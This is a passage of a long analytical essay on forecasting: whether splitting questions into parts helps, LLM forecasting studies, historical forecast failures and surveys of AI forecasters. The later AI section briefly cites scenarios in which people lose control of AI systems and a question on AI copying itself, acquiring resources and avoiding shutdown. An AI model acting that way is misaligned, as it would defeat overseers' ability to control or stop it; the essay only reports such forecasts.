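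MacGregor and Armstrong give three conditions under which splitting should work. The target should be hard to estimate directly. The parts should be easier to estimate than the whole, meaning their relative errors are smaller. The errors in the parts should also not be strongly positively correlated, because errors in the same direction compound when the parts are multiplied. If two parts are each 20 percent too high, their product is 44 percent too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). If one is 20 percent too high and the other 20 percent too low, the product is only 4 percent too low.

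We can put the three conditions into one formula. Error ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. Suppose a forecast multiplies n parts together, the logarithm of each part's error has a typical size s, and any two of these errors have correlation r. Then the typical size for the product is:

S = s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

Splitting a forecast is more accurate than guessing directly if S is smaller than the typical error of a direct guess, measured the same way. Suppose direct guesses are typically off by a factor of ten and the forecaster splits the question into five parts. If the errors are independent, splitting is more accurate as long as each part is typically off by less than a factor of 2.8. If the errors are perfectly correlated, each part must typically be off by less than a factor of about 1.6.

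This is a problem for the question about office work in 2036, because its components depend on one another and errors in judging them will probably be correlated. The component with a new mechanism may also be no easier to judge than the whole question.

Calculating an answer from parts did not make people in Oregon trust it more. People who answered directly thought that 38.9 percent of their answers were within 10 percent of the truth, but 10.9 percent were. People who split the questions expected 32.6 percent and achieved 9.0 percent, so they were also badly overconfident, though a little less than those who answered directly.

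### Splitting a probability

The error ratio suits quantities like tobacco. For yes-or-no questions, researchers usually use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of questions, p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

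Splitting may help less when the forecast is a probability. In the almanac experiments, it spared people from guessing numbers with eight or ten digits, but a probability always lies between 0 and 1, so only very rare events pose a similar problem.

Much of the recent evidence comes from large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, because they can answer the same questions under many different instructions. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024. They used 100 questions whose answers became known in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. They compared 37 of the prompts with the remaining one, which only asked for a probability.

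Three prompts asked for forecasts to be split in different ways. Splitting the event into parts made the Brier score 0.007 worse. Making a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from parts that can be guessed, made it 0.008 worse. Splitting by time made it 0.008 better. None of these differences was statistically significant.

In a second experiment with six models, a prompt written by expert forecasters made the score 0.023 worse, a statistically significant difference in the main analysis. With this prompt, the models had to think of two or three related statements and give new odds for the event if each were true. They did not have to estimate how likely the statements themselves were, and the conditional odds cannot be properly combined without those probabilities. The result is therefore evidence against incomplete splits more than against splitting in general.

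Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They took 500 questions about events in late 2025, such as whether a regulator would approve a certain drug by the end of the year. An AI system wrote three to five subquestions for each, and the model GPT-5 researched and forecast them. A second model, Gemini 3 Pro, then read everything and forecast the main question. Its Brier score was 0.132, against 0.141 when it saw only the research on the main question.

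This improvement is only borderline significant, though Bosse and colleagues call it significant. When they randomly resampled the questions 10,000 times, the forecasts with subquestions were more accurate in 94.4 percent of the samples, a little short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

The Brier score improved with subquestions because the forecasts were better calibrated. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time. Calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008. The Brier score also reflects refinement, which is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and this got slightly worse, falling from 0.091 to 0.083. All the models in the study gave "yes" too high a probability on average, so simply lowering the forecasts might have worked just as well.

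The two studies differ most in the information the models had. Schoenegger and colleagues gave them only a question and an instruction, so splitting could only rearrange what the models already knew. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, splitting added new information, because an AI system searched the web for each subquestion. Some of that information was also more recent, since the extra research was done two days after the main research. Bosse and colleagues were testing whether more effort improved forecasts, and they did not try putting the same effort into the undivided question. Their models were also later and more capable, which may have helped them use the answers to the subquestions.

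Sample size probably explains less. Schoenegger and colleagues' estimates have a margin of error of about ±0.01, so a gain of 0.009 looks unlikely from the event or Fermi prompts but is possible from splitting by time.

Checking the parts against each other may also help. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a method that makes forecasts agree across logically related questions, so that, for example, the chances of "yes" and "no" add up to 100 percent. The method improved the Brier score from 0.152 to about 0.137 on a test set of nearly 1,600 questions. This suggests that contradictions between related forecasts are worth fixing, but it does not show that splitting a forecast into parts makes it more accurate.

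### What human forecasters do

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used a language model to look for 60 patterns of reasoning in 55,463 written explanations from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. One pattern was the "Fermi breakdown", in which the forecaster divides the problem, solves each part and combines the answers. It appeared in fewer than 1 percent of the explanations, so the researchers dropped it from the analysis under a rule they had set in advance. The study doesn't show whether forecasters who split questions are more accurate. Half the explanations were 35 words or shorter, so some forecasters may have split a question without writing it down.

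In the same study, an older automatic measure of whether people compared the question with a class of past cases had a correlation of 0.28 with their accuracy over a season. The correlation is modest and may not be causal, because people who look up past cases may be more careful in other ways. Schoenegger and colleagues found weak evidence of a similar pattern in language models. The models did best with prompts about how often similar events had happened before, but the benefit was statistically significant only in a simpler, less robust analysis.

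Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested the use of precedents more directly. In their method, experts list past situations that resemble the new one, rate how similar each is and record how it ended. An administrator turns these notes into a forecast by a fixed rule, so the experts can't just pick the precedent they like best. Green and Armstrong asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Experts using their own judgment were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance, while forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time.

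The figure rose to 60 percent among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. These experts may just have been better informed, so we can't conclude that a second analogy would help everyone. Working together did not improve the forecasts.

A later test found a smaller benefit. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014), structured analogies improved accuracy by an average of 8.4 percent over unaided judgment when people forecast the impact of events such as conflicts and epidemics.

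The method still depends on how the forecaster describes the new case. Green and Armstrong later applied it to what they called "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming". *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, found the general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed". Anyone looking for past alarms is likely to think of false ones, and a fixed rule for combining analogies does not correct this bias. An AI forecaster would face the same problem when choosing whether to look for past "hypes" or past "revolutions". The choice of parts can bias a forecast similarly.

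### From months to a decade

In the almanac experiments, the parts multiplied to give the answer, and the quantities the students estimated, such as the one about Polaroid cameras, were already fixed. The tournament questions stayed open for weeks or months, and Bosse and colleagues' questions all resolved within about ten weeks of the research. Over such short periods, a forecaster can usually assume that governments and companies will keep working as they have, but that assumption is not safe for forecasts about 2036.

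The students split questions to avoid guessing huge numbers, not to match each part with its own precedents. MacGregor and Armstrong thought splitting might be useful for using different experts or sources for different parts, but they didn't test this. Bosse and colleagues came closest to matching parts with precedents, since each subquestion was researched separately, but they didn't sort their questions by whether a precedent still applied.

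Waiting until 2036 won't show whether splitting a question makes forecasts more accurate either. Suppose the true chance of some outcome is 70 percent, and a forecaster who splits the question says 70 percent while one who doesn't says 60 percent. Their expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.22 (lower is better), and the worse forecaster has a 30 percent chance of getting the better score. We would need more than 300 independent questions of this kind to tell the two apart reliably.

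## Has a single new mechanism overturned sound forecasts before?

Single new mechanisms have overturned sound forecasts before, though seldom as neatly as popular accounts suggest. We know how old forecasts turned out and can often find the step that went wrong. Some of the clearest cases come from engineering and energy, where people wrote their assumptions down.

### A bomb and a bridge

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb design, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo the largest U.S. nuclear explosion*, the designers predicted a yield of five to six megatons (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT). The actual yield was 15 megatons, 2.5 to 3 times the prediction.

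The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction in the fuel, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. About 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6, which gives off tritium when neutrons hit it. The tritium then fuses with the heavy hydrogen and releases energy. On this account, the designers treated the rest of the lithium, lithium-7, as inert, but fast enough neutrons split it and make tritium too. If so, one omitted reaction more than doubled the power of a device that the designers otherwise understood well.

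Brookings adds that the result shocked the scientists, but the official history, *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), reports that the designers had calculated a maximum yield about this large and sent it to the test's scientific leaders 11 days beforehand. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already ordered aircraft to stay far enough away to be safe from an even bigger explosion. The policy was to protect equipment against the most likely yield and people against the largest possible one, so Ogle could follow it without knowing which reaction might surprise him.

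The planners had no such margin for fallout because they trusted a precedent. In 1952 the Mike test yielded 10.4 megatons but left puzzlingly little contamination nearby, apparently because most of the debris dispersed high in the atmosphere. Partly for that reason, and partly to save money, the planners did not evacuate the atolls near Bikini before Bravo. Bravo's debris fell from the stratosphere much sooner than they expected, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation.

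Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached the atolls even at the predicted yield. Their dose records suggest that the lithium, which may explain the size of the explosion, explains only part of the disaster. The next test, Romeo, was almost three-quarters as powerful as Bravo but gave Rongelap atoll only about a sixteenth of the dose. Romeo exploded on a barge, while Bravo exploded on a reef and threw up more of the heavy particles that fall quickly.

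The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State is a clearer case. It opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, was a leading authority on how suspension bridges bend under load, and his calculations for the weight of the deck, the traffic and a steady sideways wind were sound. The bridge should have withstood a steady wind of about 120 miles per hour, but it collapsed in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. Wind pressure rises with the square of the speed, so that wind exerted about an eighth of the pressure the bridge should have withstood.

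Moisseiff had left out the way a moving deck changes the force of the wind on it. In a simplified model, θ is the angle of the deck's twist, θ′ is how fast the angle changes, θ″ is its acceleration and U is the wind speed:

Iθ″ + (c − aU)θ′ + kθ = 0

Here, I is the deck's inertia, k is its stiffness and c is the friction that slows any movement. The number a measures how strongly the wind reinforces a twist that has already begun. A twist dies away if aU is smaller than c, but if aU is larger, each swing is bigger than the last until something breaks. Moisseiff's calculations were for a deck at rest, where θ′ and θ″ are both zero. The dangerous term disappears in that case, so more precise versions of the same calculations would still have missed it.

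The mechanism was missing only from the precedents that engineers were using, and they could have found it in older ones. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, including one at Wheeling, West Virginia, in 1854. Later decks were so heavy and stiff that engineers stopped worrying that wind would destroy them, and then designers made decks slender again. A state engineer, Clark Eldridge, had planned trusses 25 feet deep for Tacoma, but Moisseiff used girders 8 feet deep on a span of 2,800 feet.

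The bridge itself had also shown warning signs. The deck bounced even while workers were building it, and shortly before the collapse Frederick Farquharson, an engineer at the University of Washington, recommended changes after testing a model. But the bouncing was up and down and had done little harm. The deck began to twist violently only on the morning it fell.

### Oil and sunlight

The geologist M. King Hubbert started from something nobody could dispute. Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, noted that American crude oil output had doubled every 8.7 years from 1880 to 1930, and that no finite resource can keep that up. Output starts at zero and must eventually return to zero. If P is the output per year and Q is all the oil that will ever come out of the ground, then Q is the area under the curve of P over time:

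Q = ∫ P dt

Hubbert estimated that the United States would produce a total of 150 billion barrels of oil (Q), of which wells had already produced about 53 billion. Because Q is the area under the production curve, that total and the output to date limited when the peak could come. He forecast that production in the continental United States would peak in the late 1960s, according to Science News' *The Oracle of Oil*, and it peaked in 1970. *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy* reports that people hailed him as a prophet, and that his forecasts later served as a reason to refuse subsidies for oil exploration.

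Output fell from about 9.6 million barrels a day in 1970 to about 5 million in 2008, and the decline looked permanent. Then companies began combining sideways drilling, which follows a thin layer of rock, with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks the rock with high-pressure fluid, on a large scale. This released oil from shale and other dense rock that ordinary wells could not profitably tap. By 2024 output was above 13 million barrels a day, more than a third higher than the 1970 record. Hubbert had also forecast that American natural gas production would peak in 1975 at about 18 trillion cubic feet a year, and wells now produce more than twice that.

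Hubbert's forecast was weak in its definition of reserves, which covered only oil that producers could extract "by methods now in use". He knew that methods mattered, and had raised an earlier estimate for the land area from 110 to 130 billion barrels partly because producers were getting more oil out of each field. His total was too low even without the shale boom, since American wells had produced more than 150 billion barrels by about 1990.

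Hubbert's own paper contained a small precedent for the shale boom. In Illinois, geologists working from the few visible rocks found most of the oil they could within about five years of 1905, and output then declined for 25 years. In 1937 companies started exploring with seismographs, and by 1940 the state's output reached a second peak considerably larger than the first. Hubbert expected a third peak in Illinois but nothing similar for the country as a whole.

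It is hard to blame Hubbert for that, because although companies had used hydraulic fracturing commercially since 1949, nobody in 1956 could have said when it would make shale oil profitable. For the first 35 years of the decline he forecast, trusting his forecast would have been more accurate than predicting a recovery every year. His forecast for the world did worse. He expected a peak in about 2000, but Science News reports that output had risen to more than 30 billion barrels a year by 2014.

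Forecasters underestimated a feedback loop in solar power. In 2009 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, published a scenario in which global solar capacity grew from about 23 gigawatts to 244 by 2030. The world passed 244 gigawatts in 2016, 14 years early, and had more than seven times that much by the end of 2024.

The agency's analysts knew that panels become cheaper as factories make more of them. For decades the price had fallen by roughly 20 percent each time cumulative production doubled. But the analysts underestimated how many more panels people would buy at the lower price, and how far those purchases would push the price down again.

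A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. At 20 percent per doubling, 10 percent more capacity makes panels about 3.2 percent cheaper. Suppose, to invent a number, that buyers install 2 percent more for every 1 percent off the price. The first 10 percent then leads to another 6.4 percent, which leads to another 4.1 percent, and so on:

10 + 6.4 + 4.1 + ... = 10 / (1 − 0.64) ≈ 28 percent

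A forecaster who leaves out the buyers' response stops at 10 percent. If each 1 percent price cut raised purchases by a little over 3 percent, each round would be as large as the one before, and growth would continue until something else stopped it, such as a shortage of land or grid connections.

The loop only partly explains the miss. The agency presented its figure as a scenario, not a forecast, and assumed that governments would adopt no new policies. But German subsidies paid for much of the early demand, and China supported a huge expansion of its factories. Still, the agency kept underestimating solar power for years after the pattern was clear.

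### A tenfold miss without a new mechanism

Not every failed forecast can be explained by a single overlooked cause. American nuclear power is an example. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated reactors, expected about 1,000 of them to be running in the country by 2000, but only 104 were.

The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, which many people blame for the nuclear industry's decline, worsened trouble that had already begun. Utilities had stopped ordering reactors by the end of 1978, and they eventually cancelled every one they had ordered since 1974.

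The forecast of 1,000 reactors can be split into total electricity demand and nuclear power's share of it. American electricity use had been growing by about 7 percent a year, and at that rate it would have multiplied by six between 1973 and 2000, but it only doubled. If nuclear power had kept its expected share, slower demand alone would have cut the 1,000 reactors to about 330. Possible causes of the further drop to 104, another factor of three, are rising construction costs, long delays, high interest rates, stricter safety rules and competition from coal.

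These causes also made each other worse. When demand slowed, utilities postponed half-built reactors, and each year of delay added interest to the bill. Every process on the list had happened before in other industries, so no new mechanism was needed to make the commission's forecast wrong by a factor of ten. That error was far larger than the one Bravo's designers made.

### Between the parts

If the lithium explanation is right, one part of the Castle Bravo yield forecast was wrong and the rest was sound. Most of the other cases are less simple. At Tacoma, Moisseiff estimated the wind and the strength of the deck separately, but the bridge failed because of how they affected each other. Hubbert treated the amount of recoverable oil as fixed, but it depends on price and technique, which both change as oil becomes scarce. The solar analysts had a reasonable idea of how much growing production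 would lower prices, but they underestimated how much lower prices would increase production.

Forecasting piece by piece can miss this kind of failure. Suppose an engineer in 1940 had listed the parts of the Tacoma problem and marked each one as familiar or new. Steel, wind, cables and traffic would all have been familiar, and she would have approved the bridge. To find the problem, she would also have had to consider pairs of parts and ask, for example, whether the deck's movement changes the force of the wind. The question about office work in 2036 has five components, and each could affect the other four, so there are 20 possible effects to check. Most will probably be small, but a forecaster who doesn't check will miss any large ones.

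All four cases also had early signs. Bravo's designers had calculated a high maximum, the Tacoma deck bounced, Illinois had its second peak, and solar prices had been falling for decades. We notice these signs because we know what followed. To judge whether they were good warnings, we also have to look at cases where similar signs appeared and the forecast held.

### New mechanisms that did not arrive

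Before the Mike test in 1952, some scientists feared the explosion would start a landslide on the atoll's underwater slope and cause a tsunami. Oceanographers and soil engineers met in Chicago to discuss the danger. Kunkle and Ristvet report that the group could not rule out a destructive wave but thought the risk too small to justify major changes to the test. The group recommended precautions and a plan for warning people. Two other researchers studied whether dust from very large bombs might cool the whole Earth and found no appreciable chance that it would. Mike caused neither a tsunami nor any noticeable change in the climate.

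These were serious people with plausible mechanisms, but this time what they feared did not happen. They still seem to have handled the uncertainty well, because the precautions did not require certainty.

Self-replicating molecular manufacturing is a longer-running example. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler described molecular machines that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each machine could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, one machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. Factories have never grown like that, so the usual manufacturing precedents would have been useless for forecasting it.

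The arithmetic is correct, but forty years later nobody has built the machine. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that nobody could, because the tools would be too bulky and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such tools, and that living cells already contain molecular machinery that builds complicated molecules. The lack of such machines today doesn't prove Smalley right, and they may still be built. But a forecaster in 1990 who set aside ordinary manufacturing precedents because the mechanism was possible in principle would have badly misjudged the next 30 years.

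Sometimes a new mechanism arrives and the forecast still holds. Penicillin kills the bacteria that cause syphilis and works much better than earlier treatments. Yet AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found that American deaths from syphilis never fell more than ten years ahead of the existing trend between 1916 and 2015. Deaths also depend on testing, access to treatment and sexual behaviour.

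### How often does it happen?

A collection of famous failures cannot show how often a new mechanism overturns a sound forecast, because it leaves out the forecasts that held. Suppose critics claim, for each of 100 sound forecasts, that some new mechanism will overturn it, and they are right about five. Textbooks include those five and leave out the other 95, which come roughly true and make dull stories. Anyone who studied only the textbook cases would conclude that the critics are always right, when they are right 5 percent of the time.

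Bravo, Tacoma, Hubbert and solar are all cases where one missing mechanism ruined a good forecast, so they show that this can happen but not how likely it is. To estimate that, we would need a list of forecasts that someone compiled before knowing the results, and I know of no such list for new mechanisms.

The closest evidence comes from a study by AI Impacts, which looked for abrupt jumps in measures of technological progress. It expressed the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by two a year, and a new invention takes it to 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it.

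*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the energy of explosives. Fifteen trends had at least one large jump, and 12 had one that was also robust. The paper traces the large, robust jumps to ten events. On average, a trend had about 0.001 such jumps a year, or roughly a 1 percent chance per decade.

That figure is a very rough guide. The researchers chose trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so they describe their results as a loose upper bound for similar trends. But some of their records include long early periods with poor data, which can lower the yearly rate. When they counted by data points instead of years, 1.4 percent of new points were large, robust jumps.

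The result also depends on what the researchers measured and how they extended the trend. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but they were not clearly an advance in explosive power per dollar. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a curve that steepens faster. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects to choosing the time window and the measure to fit a story, and the ship example shows how much such choices can change the result.

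Large jumps also seem more common in measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day. Of the 16 single-feature measures, 11 had a large jump, while none of the six measures closer to purpose did. Six is a small number, but the difference makes sense if a product's usefulness depends on several things that rarely all improve at once.

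The most serious limit for forecasting is that a forecast can fail without a jump. Solar power and shale oil overturned forecasts over several years, through sustained growth rather than a sudden jump. AI Impacts did record some changes of pace. For example, the doubling time for book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press. But the headline figure of 1 percent counts only jumps, so a forecaster who used it would leave out the kind of change that Hubbert and the solar analysts failed to predict.

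## Which parts of AI do forecasters treat as new?

Most people who forecast AI treat some parts of it as new and use historical precedents for the others, often without saying which are which.

### Where the main positions drop precedents

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on historical precedents for almost everything that happens after an invention. In his slides, Narayanan describes large language models as a new method and a code editor built on one as a product. Individuals then use such products to make simple apps, and finally people adapt to "extreme personalization", presumably meaning software made for each user. He stresses the gap between models and products, because a model's test scores don't show whether people will find a product useful. On this view, even after a sudden jump in ability, the later stages would still proceed at roughly the same speed as in the past.

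Narayanan and Kapoor also apply historical precedents to regulation and human control. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species and reject the idea that it is an agent that shapes its own future.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual impacts would not make AI a normal technology. The essay accepts that the effects may be gradual, and that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognizable in 2035. But it says that seeing AI as a mere tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs is "deeply wrong".

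This objection seems right. Precedents for adoption help us predict how fast companies will start using AI systems, but they are very little help in predicting whether anyone can control the systems once they are in use. The best answer Narayanan and Kapoor could give is that slow adoption gives people time to find and fix problems. That works only if the problems show up while the systems are still few or weak.

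*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, treats the automation of AI research as a new mechanism. In the scenario, AI systems take over the work of AI researchers, each generation speeds up work on the next, and the economy changes within a few years. In one of the two endings, people permanently lose control of the systems. The strongest reply is that if experiments still require scarce chips and months of running time, AI researchers may spend much of their time waiting for results. People who make this reply accept that the mechanism is new and dispute only how much it would speed up progress.

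The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas share much of the technologists' optimism about AI's capabilities but expect ordinary economic lags. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026), they write that an explosion in capabilities is already happening. But they think annual growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 or 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline.

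They advise people to think about how rich a country will be before working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years has grown by 4.7 percent a year, more than twice the current rate of about 2 percent. At 16.6 percent a year, it would be ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times after 30. This method guards well against careless forecasts, but it also relies on precedent. A tenfold increase sounds absurd because no large economy has ever grown that much in 15 years, and technologists think AI will change that.

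Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth needs five things to happen together:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines can make, and not on goods and services that still need human workers.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, which makes technology improve explosively.

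Multiplying five separate probabilities would make this look too unlikely, because one leap in ability would make both fast automation and automated research more likely. Automated research may not be necessary, since in the textbook model that Moll and Imas describe, replacing labour with machines can be enough to make growth explode.

They have also bet that American growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. That is a safer claim than the one they argue for, since growth of 12 percent in 2032 would prove their argument wrong without losing them the bet.

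The historian Adam Tooze distrusts historical analogies more generally. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) argues that people who feel uncertain turn to history for a reassuring story, such as that fascism lost or that governments managed the nuclear arms race. He especially dislikes comparing the AI race to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, because he thinks the two differ in their political economy. A colleague of his pointed out that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market.

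That is a useful point about one mechanism, because heavy private investment can make a technology harder to stop, but it does not show that AI has no precedents. Tooze's own account of the AI race includes junk bonds and financial engineering, which are familiar from earlier booms. A reader replied under his post that events can be new and still be explained. Some analogies are also not reassuring, such as Freitas-Groff's comparison of AGI to the arrival of a more intelligent species.

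The table sorts these positions by component. The labels are an interpretation, and a dash means the argument depends little on that component.

| Position | Ability | Investment | Adoption | Regulation | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Kept | – | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| *AI is Not Normal Technology* | Rejected | – | Mostly kept to 2035 | – | Rejected |
| *AI 2027* | Rejected | – | Adjusted: much faster | – | Rejected |
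| Moll and Imas | Rejected | Kept | Kept | – | – |
| Freitas-Groff | – | – | – | – | Several kept and weighted |
| Tooze | – | Bomb project rejected, financial booms kept | – | Managed arms race rejected | – |

No forecaster in the table rejects the adoption precedents outright. Despite their opposing titles, *AI as Normal Technology* and *AI is Not Normal Technology* make roughly similar predictions about jobs in 2035.

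### Does splitting the question show where people disagree?

If two people's AI forecasts differ because they disagree about one component, settling that disagreement should bring their forecasts closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has gathered evidence on whether this happens.

In 2022 the institute ran a tournament with 89 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 80 experts from several fields, including AI. Participants estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in at least one year before 2100. According to Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the median superforecaster's estimate fell from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, while the median AI expert's stayed at 25 percent. The gap widened from fivefold to tenfold even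 though the organisers had shared each side's arguments with the other and rewarded people for predicting the other side's answers.

The groups were often closer about the near future. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recall that superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030. (AI systems reached that standard in 2025, so both were too slow.)

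Tournament participants may have had too many questions to study each other's arguments properly. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore ran an "adversarial collaboration" in April and May 2023, in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. They recruited 11 people sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 concerned that it would. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31 hours.

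The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI. Both groups could summarize the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap.

The participants also looked for smaller questions whose answers would change their minds, mostly ones that would be settled by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a perfect question of this kind with an invented case. Alice thinks there is a 1 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, and Bob thinks there is a 40 percent chance. Both put the chance of extinction at 90 percent if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and below 1 percent if it doesn't. They disagree only about how likely that growth is,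 which Alice puts at 1 percent and Bob at 44 percent. Once they learn whether it happened, they will agree almost completely about the risk of extinction.

None of the real questions came close to this. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas and collected forecasts on the few dozen most promising. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5 percent on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48.

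The forecasts about growth help explain why the figure is so low. The median concerned participant gave a 43 percent chance of growth above 15 percent in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2 percent. The concerned group put the chance of catastrophe at 26 percent if such growth occurred and 19.75 percent if it didn't. Weighting these by the chance of growth gives 0.43 × 26 + 0.57 × 19.75, or about 22.4 percent. If the concerned group accepted the sceptics' 2 percent for growth, the result would be 19.9 percent. The sceptics put the chance of catastrophe at 0.5 percent with such growth and 0.1 percent without it, so they would stay far below 1 percent whatever they believed about growth. The calculation is only illustrative because it combines group medians, but it suggests that a twentyfold disagreement about growth accounts for only about a tenth of the disagreement about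 catastrophe.

This is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks. The researchers measured the questions one at a time, so several answers together might explain much more. Forecasters also cannot learn much about the following 70 years from questions with answers due by 2030. A consistent forecaster who starts at 0.1 percent can expect at most a 10 percent chance of ever rising above 1 percent, so the sceptics could not have expected to change their forecasts much.

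Longer-term questions showed more clearly where the groups disagreed. Both thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances that AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years: 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics.

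These groups mostly agreed that very capable AI was coming this century. They disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone and how well society would respond. Most of these disagreements are about human control of AI.

The two groups also started from different precedents. The sceptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Splitting the question exposed another disagreement about reference classes, which the short-term questions could not settle. Of the questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for both groups was whether people who shared their views would change their minds.

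Asterisk Magazine suggests that such debates fail to change minds because the arguments are weak compared with people's existing beliefs, which come from a lifetime of evidence that mostly has nothing to do with AI. That explanation fits the results, but as the magazine admits, calling an argument weak because it failed to persuade is close to a tautology.

### If AI progresses rapidly, what happens to the economy?

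Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) ran a larger survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which separated beliefs about AI's abilities from beliefs about how those abilities would affect the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The project involved the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities.

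All the forecasters gave their actual expectations for the American economy, then said what they would expect under slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people in most mental and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and can control robots in homes and factories anywhere. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so forecasters had to judge how widely people would use it.

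On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the slow one 38.6 percent. The table shows the median forecasts for annual growth.

| Group | 2025–2029, actual expectation | 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049, actual expectation | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
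| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |

Even the economists who imagined rapid progress expected less growth than Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent. Their most common reason was slow and uneven adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. They applied these precedents even to a world in which AI itself might redesign jobs.

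The economists did expect large changes if AI progressed rapidly. Their median forecast was that 55 percent of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, down from about 62 percent now. They were also much less sure of what would happen. Their pooled forecasts gave a 10 percent chance that economic growth in 2045–2049 would be at least 8.4 percent in that scenario.

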